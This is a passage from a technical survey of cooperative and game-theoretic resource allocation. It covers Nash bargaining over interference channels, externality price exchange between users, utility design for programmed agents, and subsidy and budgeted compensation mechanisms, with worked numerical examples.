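where $S_n$ is its signal-to-noise ratio when it spreads its power over the whole band.

Whether an agreement is possible depends on how much of the band each user needs to match its equilibrium rate. If user $n$ faces interference of $y_n$ times the noise at equilibrium, this minimum share solves

$$\left(1+\frac{S_n}{\rho}\right)^{\rho} = 1+\frac{S_n}{1+y_n}.$$

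A bargaining solution exists exactly when the minimum shares add up to no more than 1. For two identical users with a cross gain of $\alpha$, Leshem and Zehavi show that $S \ge 1/(2\alpha^2)$ is enough. The exact threshold, $(1-2\alpha)/(2\alpha^2)$, is lower and matches the one in the two-band example, where $S = P/2$. If both users' signal strengths rise in a fixed ratio, an agreement eventually becomes possible for any cross gains.

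*Bargaining Over the Interference Channel*, by Leshem and Zehavi, includes an example in which user 1's signal is 100 times the noise and user 2's is about 32 times the noise. The relative gain of the interference is 0.4 at user 1 and 0.7 at user 2. The bargaining solution gives user 1 about two-thirds of the band, and the two users get 1.6 and 4 times their equilibrium rates, respectively. Their total rate is within 1 per cent of the highest that any division of the band allows, whereas the equilibrium total is only 51 per cent of that maximum.

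User 1 gets part of its share because of the disagreement point. If disagreement meant a rate of zero for both users, the same formula would divide the band almost equally. But competition would leave user 2 with very little, partly because of user 1's own interference, so user 1 gets more. The solution therefore reflects bargaining power realistically, but it is hard to defend as a standard of fairness.

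### Dividing many bands

Real channels are better at some frequencies than at others, so users have to agree on who gets which band. Leshem and Zehavi make this problem manageable by replacing the total power budget with a cap on power in each band, of the kind that regulators impose. At the equilibrium, every user then transmits at the cap in every band. Under an agreement, the users take turns transmitting in each band and choose what fraction of the time each one gets.

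Finding the bargaining solution is then a convex problem. For two users, an algorithm can solve it by ranking the $K$ bands by $R_1(k)/R_2(k)$, where $R_1(k)$ and $R_2(k)$ are the rates the users would get from having band $k$ to themselves. User 1 gets the bands at the top and user 2 those at the bottom, with at most one band shared between them. The algorithm finds the boundary by moving down the list until the ratio for the next band falls below the ratio of user 1's total gain to user 2's. The number of steps grows as $K\log K$. With $N$ users whose rate ratios all differ between bands, at most $N(N-1)/2$ bands are shared.

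Leshem and Zehavi's tutorial works through six bands, with equilibrium rates of 15 for user 1 and 10 for user 2:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1's rate alone | 14 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| User 2's rate alone | 6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Ratio | 2.33 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| User 1's share of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If user 1 has the first three bands and a fraction $t$ of the fourth, its gain over the equilibrium is $22+10t$ and user 2's is $43-15t$. The product of these gains is highest at $t = 1/3$, where user 1's rate is 40.3 and user 2's is 48. The total rate is then 88.3, compared with 25 at the equilibrium and 90 if each band goes to whichever user gets more from it.

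The 2007 paper also simulated 25 random channels for each pair of interference levels. The channels had 32 bands, a signal averaging 1,000 times the noise, and interference from 0.1 to 1 times the signal's strength. The user who gained less from the agreement had an equilibrium rate between 0.29 and 0.67 times its bargained rate. On channels that are the same at all frequencies, with cross gains of 0.7, the total rate at equilibrium fell as low as 0.18 times the bargained total when signals were strong.

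The simulations with 32 bands may overstate the loss under a single power budget. A selfish user with a cap on each band has no reason to use less than full power on any band, whereas a user with a single budget concentrates its power on its better bands, which may differ from the other user's. The bargaining solution is harder to compute with a single budget, although Leshem and Zehavi had found an algorithm for it by 2009.

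Bargaining requires more information than water-filling. Each user must know the gains between all the transmitters and receivers, or at least their statistics, which users can exchange at a low rate. The users must also keep to the agreement. In the two-band example with a cross gain of 0.5 and $P = 100$, a user that breaks the agreement by water-filling raises its own rate by only 2.5 per cent, from 6.66 to 6.82, but cuts the other's by more than half, to 3.07. Without an outside authority, the agreement needs another deterrent, such as the threat of returning to the equilibrium when the users interact repeatedly.

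## Exchanging prices to raise total payoff

Players can raise their total payoff with less information than bargaining requires if each player tells the others how much their actions reduce its payoff, and each then chooses as though the losses it causes were its own.

### Charging for harm

In the additively coupled games of Su and van der Schaar, player $m$ announces to player $n$ a price for each use $k$:

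$$\pi_{mn}^k = -\frac{\partial u_m}{\partial a_n^k}.$$

This is the payoff that $m$ loses when $n$ spends one more unit there. If the spending helps $m$, as a gift to a common project does, the price is negative and acts as a subsidy. Player $n$ adds up the prices it receives and, within its budget, maximises

$$u_n(a_n, a_{-n}) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_n^k \sum_{m\ne n}\pi_{mn}^k .$$

With the prices and the others' actions held fixed, every use that player $n$ spends on (and has not filled to a cap) must satisfy

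$$\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial a_n^k} - \sum_{m\ne n}\pi_{mn}^k = \lambda_n .$$

Substituting the definition of the price turns this into the condition for the cooperative optimum, which includes the externality term missing from the Nash equilibrium condition. The players do not have to pay each other, provided each acts as if they did.

In the server game with ten identical users and $\beta = 1$, if user $n$ sends one more packet per second, each other user $m$ loses $a_m$ in payoff. User $n$'s total charge for that increase is therefore the combined rate of the other nine. Subtracting this charge from the slope of user $n$'s own payoff gives $\mu - 2A$, where $A$ is the total load. This is zero at the optimum, where the load is half the server's capacity.

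Correct prices are not enough if all the players respond to them in full at once. At the equilibrium, each user sends $\mu/11$ and faces a charge of $9\mu/11$ per unit, so it does best to stop sending. If all ten stop, no user harms another, so every price falls to zero. Each user's best response is then to send $\mu/2$. Together they send five times the server's capacity, and in the next round they all stop again.

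### Gradient play and the Jacobi update

Su and van der Schaar analyse two procedures in which players move in smaller steps. A round of gradient play goes as follows:

1. Each player calculates its prices at the current actions and sends them to the others.
2. Player $n$ subtracts its total charge from the slope of its own payoff in each use, and changes its spending there by a step size $\kappa$ times the result:
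$$a_n^k \;\leftarrow\; a_n^k + \kappa\Big(\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial a_n^k} - \sum_{m\ne n}\pi_{mn}^k\Big).$$
3. If the new amounts exceed the budget or another limit, the player replaces them with the nearest amounts that fit.

The Jacobi update begins with the same exchange of prices. Player $n$ then works out its full best response $B_n$ to the prices and the others' current actions, but moves only a fraction $\kappa$ of the way there:

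$$a_n^k \;\leftarrow\; a_n^k + \kappa\,\big(B_n^k - a_n^k\big), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1 .$$

If the ten server users start from their equilibrium and use the Jacobi update with $\kappa = 0.1$, they reach the optimum in six rounds. With $\kappa = 0.2$, they keep oscillating around it.

The steps must be smaller when the slope of total payoff can change more quickly. Let $L$ be the most the slope can change per unit of movement. Su and van der Schaar prove that if $\kappa < 2/L$, gradient play converges and never lowers the total payoff. A finite $L$ exists if each $h_n^k$ has bounded curvature and the slopes of each $g_n^k$ do not change too abruptly. For the Jacobi update, each $h_n^k$ must also have a curvature of at least some $c > 0$ everywhere, and $\kappa$ must not exceed $2c/L$ or 1. An earlier pricing algorithm, for users whose payoffs were not separable across channels, allowed only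 one user to move at a time. With separable payoffs, all users can move at once.

In general, the players exchange on the order of $KN^2$ prices per round, because each one sends a separate price to every other player for every use. If a player's payoff depends on the others only through the total interference it receives, one price per use is enough, and the count falls to $KN$. A transmitter that receives signal power $S_m$ against noise and interference of $I_m$ in some band announces the harm per unit of interference,

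$$\pi_m = \frac{S_m}{I_m\,(I_m + S_m)}$$

(with rates in natural logarithms), and user $n$ multiplies this by the gain from its own transmitter to receiver $m$. With five players and three uses, the number of messages drops from 60 to 15.

Su and van der Schaar tested both procedures on their network of five servers with three classes of traffic. With $\kappa = 0.2$, both procedures reduced the total delay in every round and converged to the same value, strictly below the delay at the Nash equilibrium. The Jacobi update converged faster because it moves toward the solution of a local approximation to the joint problem, whereas gradient play only follows the slope. The joint problem is convex in this network, so both procedures were guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

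*Decomposition by Partial Linearization* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2013) extends priced best responses to a much wider class of payoffs. Each player also subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its new and current actions. If the penalty is large enough, the players can move all the way to their best responses in every round without overshooting. Players who do not know $L$ can instead use steps that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. The best responses can also be approximate if the errors shrink fast enough.

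Scutari and colleagues also show that a point where the procedure stops is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player pays the prices calculated at that point. Nobody can calculate those prices before finding the point, so this result does not give a faster way to find it.

### Where the climb can stop

Both procedures stop at any stationary point, where the first-order conditions of the joint problem hold. If total payoff is concave in all the actions together, every stationary point is a cooperative optimum. Data rates under interference are not concave in this sense, so the procedures can stop at a point that is not a cooperative optimum, as in the two-band example with $P = 100$ and a cross gain of 0.5.

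At the even split, one more unit of power in either band adds 0.0190 to a user's own rate and takes 0.0183 from the other user's. The net gain is positive, so both users spend their whole budgets. It is also the same in both bands, so gradient play and the Jacobi update stay at the even split, where the efficiency is 0.46.

A small asymmetry between the users is enough to start raising the total payoff. Suppose user 1 begins with 51 units in band 1 and 49 in band 2, and user 2 begins with the reverse. User 1 faces a lower charge in band 1, where user 2 has less signal to lose, and user 2 faces a lower charge in band 2. Each user moves more units into its cheaper band, which widens the difference in charges, until they occupy separate bands with an efficiency of 1. If both had started with the same small surplus in the same band, they would have returned to the even split.

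The climb can be very slow. Gradient play is guaranteed to converge in this example for steps below about 0.69, but with $\kappa = 0.5$ it takes roughly 17,000 rounds, more than half of them within ten units of the even split. The Jacobi update with the same step comes within one unit of separate bands in ten rounds. However, because the payoff curves are almost flat at high power, the Jacobi update is guaranteed to converge only for steps below about 0.00004, far below the 0.5 used here.

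A random nudge does not help at a stationary point that is a local optimum. Suppose user 1's noise is 1 in band 1 and 4 in band 2, user 2's is the reverse, and each starts with all its power in its noisier band. Moving one unit of power to the quieter band would raise a user's rate in that band by about 0.03 but lower the other user's rate by 0.17, so neither user moves any. Each gets a rate of 4.7, but would get 6.7 if they swapped bands. If the users start from the Nash equilibrium, where each gets only 3.0, they already have slightly more power in their quieter bands, and exchanging prices leads them to the better assignment.

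No fast procedure is likely to avoid this problem in general. *Dynamic Spectrum Management* (2015) proves that two related tasks, maximising the lowest rate and minimising total power, are strongly NP-hard even with only two bands. It concludes that approximate or local optima are the more realistic aim.

### Updates without a common clock

Announcing interference prices predates these two procedures. *Distributed Interference Compensation for Wireless Networks* (Huang, Berry and Honig, 2006) studies users who share one channel and each choose a power between a minimum and a maximum. User $n$'s payoff is an increasing, concave function of $\gamma_n$, its signal divided by noise plus interference. Without messages, every user transmits at maximum power, because more power always raises its own $\gamma_n$.

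In the asynchronous distributed pricing algorithm, each user announces one price for the interference it receives. It occasionally recalculates this price and, at possibly different times, sets its power to the full best response to the latest prices. Users need no common schedule or step size. Each user must know its own payoff function, its own channel and $\gamma_n$, the announced prices, and the gains from its transmitter to the other receivers. It can measure these gains if each receiver regularly broadcasts a test signal and the channel is the same in both directions.

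Full best responses made the server users overshoot, so the algorithm needs a different argument for convergence. Huang and colleagues split each user into two imaginary players, one that sets the power and one that sets the price. Reversing the sign of the prices can make this a supermodular game, in which a higher action by one player never lowers another's best response. If powers and prices start at an extreme, they then move in one direction until they reach a stationary point.

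This works for any number of users if the relative risk aversion of each payoff function, $-\gamma u''(\gamma)/u'(\gamma)$, always lies between 1 and 2. Under slightly stricter conditions, the joint problem also becomes concave when the powers are expressed as logarithms. It then has only one stationary point, the global optimum, which the algorithm reaches from any start. The payoff $\log\gamma$ qualifies, but the data rate $\log(1+\gamma)$ does not, because its relative risk aversion, $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, is below 1. The rate is close to $\log\gamma$ when signals are strong, but $\log\gamma$ falls without limit as a user's power goes to zero, so using it rules out solutions that switch a user off.

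Huang and colleagues simulated ten users with logarithmic payoffs, placed at random in a square ten metres across. The algorithm converged about ten times faster than a gradient method with a step of 0.01, and larger steps often kept the gradient method from converging at all. For several channels, they give each user an additional price on its own power, which no other user needs to know. The user raises this price when it exceeds its power budget and lowers it when it has power to spare.

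### Prices for capacity and prices for harm

Network utility maximisation, which Kelly and others developed in the 1990s, also coordinates users through prices. Each user's payoff depends only on its own rate, and users affect one another only through limited link capacities. The price of a link is the shadow price of its capacity, so the link can compute it by comparing its load with its capacity, without any information about users' payoffs. Because the joint problem is concave, the prices lead to the global optimum. Externality prices, by contrast, have to come from the players who suffer the harm, and they exist even when no shared limit binds.

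Some problems with coupled payoffs are still convex. In *Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (2026), several sources divide their traffic among three servers in response to congestion prices. After 70 rounds, the average delay cost was 2.0157, which matched a central solver's optimum to twelve decimal places. An individual source's delay may rise, because the procedure minimises the total.

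Other recent work reduces what players have to know or whom they have to hear from. *Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality* (2025) describes aggregative optimisation, in which each player's cost depends on its own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as the total load on a server. With the method in *Model-Free Aggregative Cooperative Optimization via Randomized Gradient-Free Minimization and Exploration Momentum* (2026), players do not need to know the formula for their costs. They estimate slopes by comparing costs at slightly different actions, and use tracking variables to estimate how their actions affect the total. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) develops a consensus-based algorithm for problems with both coupled payoffs and shared constraints.

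### Faster methods with the same price

Wireless engineers have long maximised total data rates with methods formulated without prices, such as the weighted minimum mean-squared error (WMMSE) algorithm. *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) shows that WMMSE is a special case of fractional programming, a general technique for optimising ratios. Khan (2026), in *The Interference-Conjugate Transform*, proves that both methods, along with two others from 2026, charge each user a price of exactly $S/(I(I+S))$ per unit of interference.

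All of these methods replace the total rate with a simpler function that lies below it everywhere and touches it at the current powers. Maximising this function can't lower the true total, so the user needs no step size. The function is linear in interference, so each user can solve its own part separately. Khan shows that such a function can touch the true rate only if its slope in interference equals the price above, so the methods differ only in how they approximate the effect of a user's own signal. WMMSE overestimates the curvature of this effect by a factor of about $\gamma/2$ when signals are strong, which leads to very small power changes.

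Khan derives the closest approximation of this kind. With equal weights on all users, user $n$ adds up its charge per unit of power, $c_n = \sum_{m\ne n} H_{nm}\pi_m$, and sets

$$\rho_n = \frac{H_{nn}\,\pi_n}{c_n}, \qquad \text{new power} = \frac{\rho_n^2}{(1+\rho_n)\,H_{nn}\,\pi_n},$$

within its power limits. The messages are the same as in asynchronous pricing, but the total rate never falls, even for payoffs such as $\log(1+\gamma)$.

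Khan simulated 500 random networks of each of two kinds. The table gives the median number of rounds that each method took to come within 0.1 per cent of its own final total:

| Method | 7 links, one per cell | 28 direct links between devices |
|---|---|---|
| WMMSE and fractional programming | 1,704 | 4,350 |
| The two newer methods | 34 | 35 |
| Khan's update | 17 | 18 |

The methods can also end at different stationary points, and none guarantees the global optimum. In the seven-link networks, Khan's update finished more than 0.1 per cent above fractional programming in 38 per cent of cases and more than 0.1 per cent below it in 3 per cent, partly because fractional programming was still improving after 5,000 rounds. The difference was clearer when 84 users took turns transmitting and the aim was to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their average rates. Fractional programming with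 500 rounds per time slot still ended well below Khan's update with 50, a gap equivalent to about 7 per cent of the users' geometric mean rate. Since extra rounds did not close the gap, most of it came from fractional programming stopping at worse points.

### Overstating the harm

All these procedures assume that players report their prices honestly. A player that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to overstate its price, because doing so makes the others hold back and does not reduce its own payoff. Huang and colleagues show that if users chose their own prices, each would announce one high enough to force everyone else down to minimum power.

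Even a small exaggeration can have a large effect. Let two identical users with $\beta = 1$ share a server with a capacity of 1. With honest prices and equal starting rates, gradient play leads each to send 0.25 and get a payoff of 0.125. Now suppose user 1 announces 1 per cent more than the true harm, and both users otherwise follow the procedure. User 2's slope after charges is then always slightly lower than user 1's, so its rate keeps falling relative to user 1's until it reaches zero. User 1 ends up sending 0.5 and getting the entire total payoff of 0.25. The sum of payoffs is still optimal, so a measure of efficiency based on it would not reveal the manipulation.

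If both users exaggerate, the total payoff can fall too. Suppose each announces three times the true harm and they start from equal rates. Each then sends only 1/6 and gets a payoff of 1/9, the same as at the Nash equilibrium without prices.

Huang and colleagues suggest building the algorithm into handsets so that users can't easily alter the prices. That is plausible when one manufacturer or regulator controls the devices. They also point out that a user could mislead the others by sending its test signal at the wrong power, because users estimate gains from one another's test signals.

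Real payments may be needed when players control their own messages. *A Mutual Compensation Mechanism for Efficient Decentralized Network Management* (Rodriguez, 2003) applies a mechanism from economics under which selfish terminals end up compensating one another for interference. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025), a central authority publishes the algorithm in advance. Players submit messages while it runs, and each submits a payment proposal once the outcome is known.

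## Changing the players' objectives by design or payment

Price exchange relies on players to report prices honestly and act on them. Someone outside the game can instead change what the players maximise, so that their usual best responses lead to a better outcome. An engineer programming a fleet of robots can choose their payoffs freely, but a funder dealing with people or firms has to pay them from a limited budget.

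### Assigning payoffs to programmed agents

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) studies agents who each select a set of resources, such as targets to defend or areas to watch. If $j$ agents select resource $r$, it adds $v_r\,w(j)$ to welfare, where $v_r$ is its value and $w(1) = 1$. The designer chooses a function $f$ and gives each of those agents a utility of $v_r\,f(j)$ from the resource. The designer has to know $w$, but not the number of agents, the values of the resources or the options each agent will have. A pure equilibrium exists for every choice of $f$.

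Two rules are standard:

- Equal sharing sets $f(j) = w(j)/j$, so the agents at a resource split the welfare it produces.
- Marginal contribution sets $f(j) = w(j) - w(j-1)$, so each agent gets what the group would lose if it left.

An agent whose payoff is its marginal contribution to total welfare has the same best responses as it would if its payoff were total welfare, because the two payoffs differ only by an amount the agent cannot influence.

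In a covering problem, a site's value counts once, however many agents cover it. Equal sharing gives each of $j$ agents at a site $1/j$ of its value. Marginal contribution gives an agent the full value if it is alone at the site and nothing if other agents are there too.

In a three-site problem adapted from Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, agent 1 can cover site A, worth 1, or site B, worth 1.1. Agent 2 can cover B or site C, worth 0.1. The optimum is for agent 1 to cover A and agent 2 to cover B, for a total of 2.1. Under marginal contribution, agent 1 at B and agent 2 at C is an equilibrium with a total of 1.2, because agent 2 would get nothing for joining agent 1 at B. Under equal sharing, agent 2 would get 0.55 for joining, so it moves to B. Agent 1 then moves to A, where it gets 1 instead of 0.55,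 and the agents reach the optimum.

A two-site problem has the opposite result. Agent 1 can cover site D, worth 1, or site E, worth 0.45, and agent 2 can cover only D. Under equal sharing, agent 1 covers D for a payoff of 0.5 and leaves E uncovered. Under marginal contribution, it covers E.

| Payoff to each of two agents at a site, as a fraction of its value | Efficiency of the worst equilibrium, three sites | Efficiency of the worst equilibrium, two sites |
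|---|---|---|
| 0 (marginal contribution) | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (equal sharing) | 1 | 0.69 |

A payoff of 0.3 solves both problems, but the designer has to choose the payoff before knowing the sites' values, and 0.3 would fail for other values.

### Finding the best rule

Paccagnan and colleagues find the worst game for a given $f$ with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It needs only two options per agent, the one it takes at the worst equilibrium and the one it takes at the optimum. Each resource then has three counts: $x$ agents use it only at the equilibrium, $y$ use it in both outcomes and $z$ use it only at the optimum. Let $\theta(x,y,z)$ be the total value of the resources with those counts. The program maximises optimal welfare,

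$$\sum \theta(x,y,z)\,w(y+z),$$

subject to an equilibrium welfare of 1 and the condition

$$\sum \theta(x,y,z)\,\big[x f(x+y) - z f(x+y+1)\big] \ge 0 .$$

This condition uses the sum, over all agents, of what each would lose by switching to its part of the optimum, minus what it would gain. In a true equilibrium, the condition must hold for each agent separately, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that using the sum gives the same answer.

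Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In the dual, the designer can make $f$ an unknown too. The task is to find the payoffs and the smallest number $R$ for which

$$w(y+z) + x f(x+y) - z f(x+y+1) \le R\,w(x+y)$$

for all possible counts, with $f(1) \ge 1$. The guaranteed efficiency is $1/R$. With $n$ agents there are $n+1$ unknowns, and the number of constraints grows as $n^2$.

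For two agents in a covering problem with $f(1) = 1$, the two constraints that matter are $R \ge 2 - f(2)$ and $R \ge 1 + f(2)$. A low $f(2)$ makes agents avoid a site that someone else has covered, as in the three-site problem, and a high $f(2)$ makes them crowd together, as in the two-site problem. The best choice is equal sharing, $f(2) = 1/2$, which gives $R = 3/2$ and a guarantee of 2/3. For three agents, the best payoffs are $f(1) = 1$, $f(2) = 3/7$ and $f(3) = 2/7$, with a guarantee of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for equal sharing.

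As the number of agents grows, equal sharing's guarantee falls to 1/2, which is all that marginal contribution guarantees even for two agents. The best rule still guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. Its payoffs are

$$f(j) = \frac{(j-1)!}{e-1}\left(e - \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right),$$

which gives 1, 0.42, 0.25, 0.18 and so on. According to Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, no fast central algorithm can guarantee more. The designer therefore loses nothing in the worst case by leaving the choices to the agents, provided that they reach an equilibrium.

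The smoothness argument cannot establish the figure of 0.63. Its first step replaces welfare with the sum of payoffs, which must not exceed welfare. Under the best rule, a large crowd at one site receives in total only about 58 per cent of the site's value, so the sum can be well below welfare. Paccagnan and colleagues show that equal sharing always gets the highest smoothness bound among the rules that the argument covers. For covering problems that bound is 1/2, so a designer who relied on smoothness would choose equal sharing, the worse rule. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* shows that smoothness bounds are also inexact when a designer taxes the users of congested roads.

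The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) derives exact formulas for problems with diminishing or increasing returns. It applies the method to assigning vehicles to targets and to storing data in a wireless network.

### Agents who cannot see one another

An agent can calculate its payoff only if it knows how many others have selected the same resource. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends the linear program to agents who can observe only some of the others. In covering problems, a single missing link reduces the best possible guarantee from 0.63 to at most 1/2.

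A small example shows why. Agent 1 can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, while agent 2 can cover only A. If agent 1 cannot see agent 2, both sites look equally good to it under any rule, so there is an equilibrium where both agents cover A and welfare is half the optimum. With a third agent who sees nobody and can cover A or a site C worth 1, welfare in the worst equilibrium is a third of the optimum.

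Singh and Brown prove that marginal contribution still guarantees 1/2 if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. In their calculations for other problems with diminishing returns, the rule designed for full information remained close to the best possible when some agents could see nobody. A designer therefore has little reason to prepare a separate rule for each communication failure.

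With increasing returns, letting agents observe one another does not change the best guarantee. Suppose ten agents can each use a private resource worth 1 or a common one that produces $j^2$ when $j$ agents use it. If all ten use their private resources, an agent who moved alone to the common resource would get the same payoff under any rule, so this is an equilibrium. Its total is 10, when 100 was possible. Giving every agent a payoff of the full value $v_r$, regardless of how many others use the resource, achieves the best guarantee for such problems, and agents can follow this rule without observing one another.

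### Stopping before equilibrium

Agents may take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, and the situation may change before they get there. Konda and colleagues therefore ask what a rule guarantees after $k$ rounds if no resource is in use at the start. In each round, the agents take turns making one best response each.

The best guarantee depends on the curvature $C$ of the welfare function, which is the fraction by which an extra agent's contribution eventually falls. $C$ is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first, and 1 in a covering problem. The best guarantee is $1 - C/2$ after one round and $1 - C/e$ at equilibrium. After any fixed number of rounds, it is no higher than after one.

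| Rule | One round, $C = 1$ | Equilibrium, $C = 1$ | One round, $C = 0.5$ | Equilibrium, $C = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent maximises total welfare | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best rule for one round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best rule at equilibrium | 0 | 0.63 | At most 0.73 | 0.82 |

The zero in the table comes from crowding. Suppose all agents can cover one common site worth 1, and each agent after the first also has a site of its own. Agent $j$'s own site is worth slightly less than $f(j)$, its payoff for being the $j$th agent at the common site. In the first round, each agent in turn chooses the common site, which leaves all the other sites uncovered. Efficiency is then 0.41 with ten agents and 0.26 with a hundred, and it approaches zero as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, four move to their own sites in the second round, which raises efficiency to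 0.82, and no agent moves after that.

A designer can avoid the worst of this at little cost. For covering problems, Konda and colleagues derive the highest one-round guarantee that is compatible with each guarantee at equilibrium:

| Guarantee at equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee after one round | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0 |

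Giving up 0.002 of the long-run guarantee raises the short-run guarantee from nothing to 0.36.

Typical problems are much less sensitive to the rule. Konda and colleagues simulated 100 random problems in which 20 agents defended 30 targets and each defence succeeded half the time. The one-round rule had the best worst case after one round, but average performance differed little between the rules. After two rounds, welfare hardly changed.

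### Subsidies that scale payoffs

All these results assume that agents maximise whatever the designer assigns. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) therefore treats cooperative agents, whose decision rules an engineer can write, separately from agents with their own interests. To change what self-interested agents do, someone has to add to their existing payoffs.

In the linear public good game, a small subsidy fund can fail if it is split equally among the players but work if it is concentrated on some of them. With 20 players and $m = 0.5$, a subsidy of 0.51 per unit exceeds the 0.5 that a player loses by giving a unit, so everyone gives everything. This costs 10.2 and raises total welfare from 20 to 200, not counting the subsidy. If the fund holds only 5.1 and offers everyone 0.255 per unit, nobody gives. If it instead offers 0.51 to ten of the players, those ten give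 everything and welfare is 110.

Bilò, Bove and Vinci, in *Utility-Sharing Games*, study subsidies for players who each choose one resource and split its output equally with its other users. The subsidies can multiply a player's payoff by at most $\alpha$. The best mechanism offers the full factor $\alpha$ to players who join a resource with fewer users than it has at the optimum, and no subsidy at overcrowded resources.

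For example, suppose four workers each choose either a main project, worth 1 in total however many work on it, or one of three small projects worth 0.2 each. If all four choose the main project, each gets 0.25 and none wants to leave, so the total is 1, although 1.6 is possible. With $\alpha = 2$, a small project pays 0.4 to the worker who takes it. Two workers leave the main project, and the other two stay because they get 0.5 each. The total rises to 1.4, and the subsidies cost 0.4. A factor of 3 brings the workers to the optimum, but the subsidies on the small projects alone then cost 1.2.

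With $n$ players, the guaranteed efficiency is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 1 - 1/n},$$

and no other mechanism with the same limit on $\alpha$ can guarantee more. The guarantee is better if the form of the output is known. The table gives the figures for any number of players:

| Factor $\alpha$ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output with diminishing returns | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
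| Output proportional to the square root of the number of users | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

Bilò and colleagues leave subsidies out of welfare because the players gain exactly what the funder loses. To run the mechanism, the funder must know how many users each resource has at the optimum. This is easy to calculate because the players are interchangeable, so a greedy algorithm can place them one at a time where each adds the most. The mechanism is useful to a funder who knows the best assignment but can't impose it. However, it limits the subsidy only in proportion to what each resource produces, so the total may exceed a fixed budget.

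### Paying for participation from a fixed budget

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, July 2026) starts with a platform that has a fixed budget $B$ to pay people who contribute videos, data or computing power. Each agent $i$ has a private cost $c_i$ and decides whether to take part. The platform sees the set $S$ of participants and knows its value $v(S)$, which never falls as agents join and has diminishing returns. It cannot see the costs, so payments can depend only on $S$. Efficiency here means $v(S)$ divided by the highest value of any group whose costs add up to at most $B$, so it does not count the agents' own payoffs.

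The marginal-contribution payment to participant $i$ is

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)} .$$

Because returns diminish, the marginal contributions add up to no more than $v(S)$, so the payments never exceed the budget. If every cost is below $B$, a pure equilibrium exists, because each time an agent gains by joining or leaving a group with positive value, the product of $v(S)$ and the factors $1 - c_i/B$ of the group's members rises.

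Let $\lambda$ be the largest cost as a fraction of the budget. An agent stays out of an equilibrium group $S$ only if the payment for joining would not exceed its cost, and this implies

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \le \frac{c_i}{B - c_i}\,v(S).$$

With diminishing returns, the optimal value exceeds $v(S)$ by at most the sum of these amounts over the optimal agents who stayed out. Their costs total at most $B$ and none is above $\lambda B$, so the sum is at most $v(S)/(1-\lambda)$. Hence

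$$\text{efficiency} \ge \frac{1-\lambda}{2-\lambda}.$$

This is 0.33 if a single agent's cost can be half the budget, 0.47 if it can be a tenth, and close to 0.5 if all costs are tiny.

The guarantee is nearly exact. Suppose the budget is 100 and an established creator is worth 100 and has no costs. Ten newcomers are each worth 11 and have costs of 10. If only the established creator takes part, a newcomer who joined would be paid $100 \times 11/111$, or about 9.9, which is less than their costs, so all ten stay out. The platform gets 100, but it could have got 210 by using the budget to cover the newcomers' costs. It spends the whole budget on someone who would have contributed for nothing, because it can't tell who needs the money.

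Better payment formulas do not remove this problem. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs and always has a pure equilibrium can guarantee more than half the optimal value, however small the costs are. An example with a budget of 100 and 18 equally valuable agents shows why this holds for rules that treat equal contributors equally. Nine of the agents have no costs, and the other nine have costs of 10.1 each. If the first nine take part, a tenth participant could be paid at most 10, so the other nine stay out, even though the budget would cover the total cost of all 18, which is 90.9.

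A familiar alternative is to pay each agent its Shapley value, which is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, recently launched a scheme that pays publishers this way. Shapley payments always use the whole budget, but Anagnostides and colleagues construct a four-agent game that has no pure equilibrium under these payments, even when costs are a tiny fraction of the budget. If agents learn from experience and reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, Shapley and marginal-contribution payments both guarantee at least $(1-2\lambda)/2$ when $\lambda$ is below 1/2. This guarantee is also useful for marginal-contribution payments because agents who keep making improving moves can take exponentially many steps to reach a pure equilibrium.

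When a single cost can equal or exceed the budget, no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee an efficiency above $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n \ge 3$ agents, even if indifferent agents do what the platform prefers. The platform can instead choose at random between two rules and announce either marginal-contribution payments or a prize of the whole budget for the participant who is most valuable alone. This guarantees an expected efficiency of at least 1/3 for any number of agents, again if indifferent agents favour the platform. The best known auction that gives agents a reason to report their costs truthfully guarantees 0.26 for the same class of values, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the agents finding an equilibrium.

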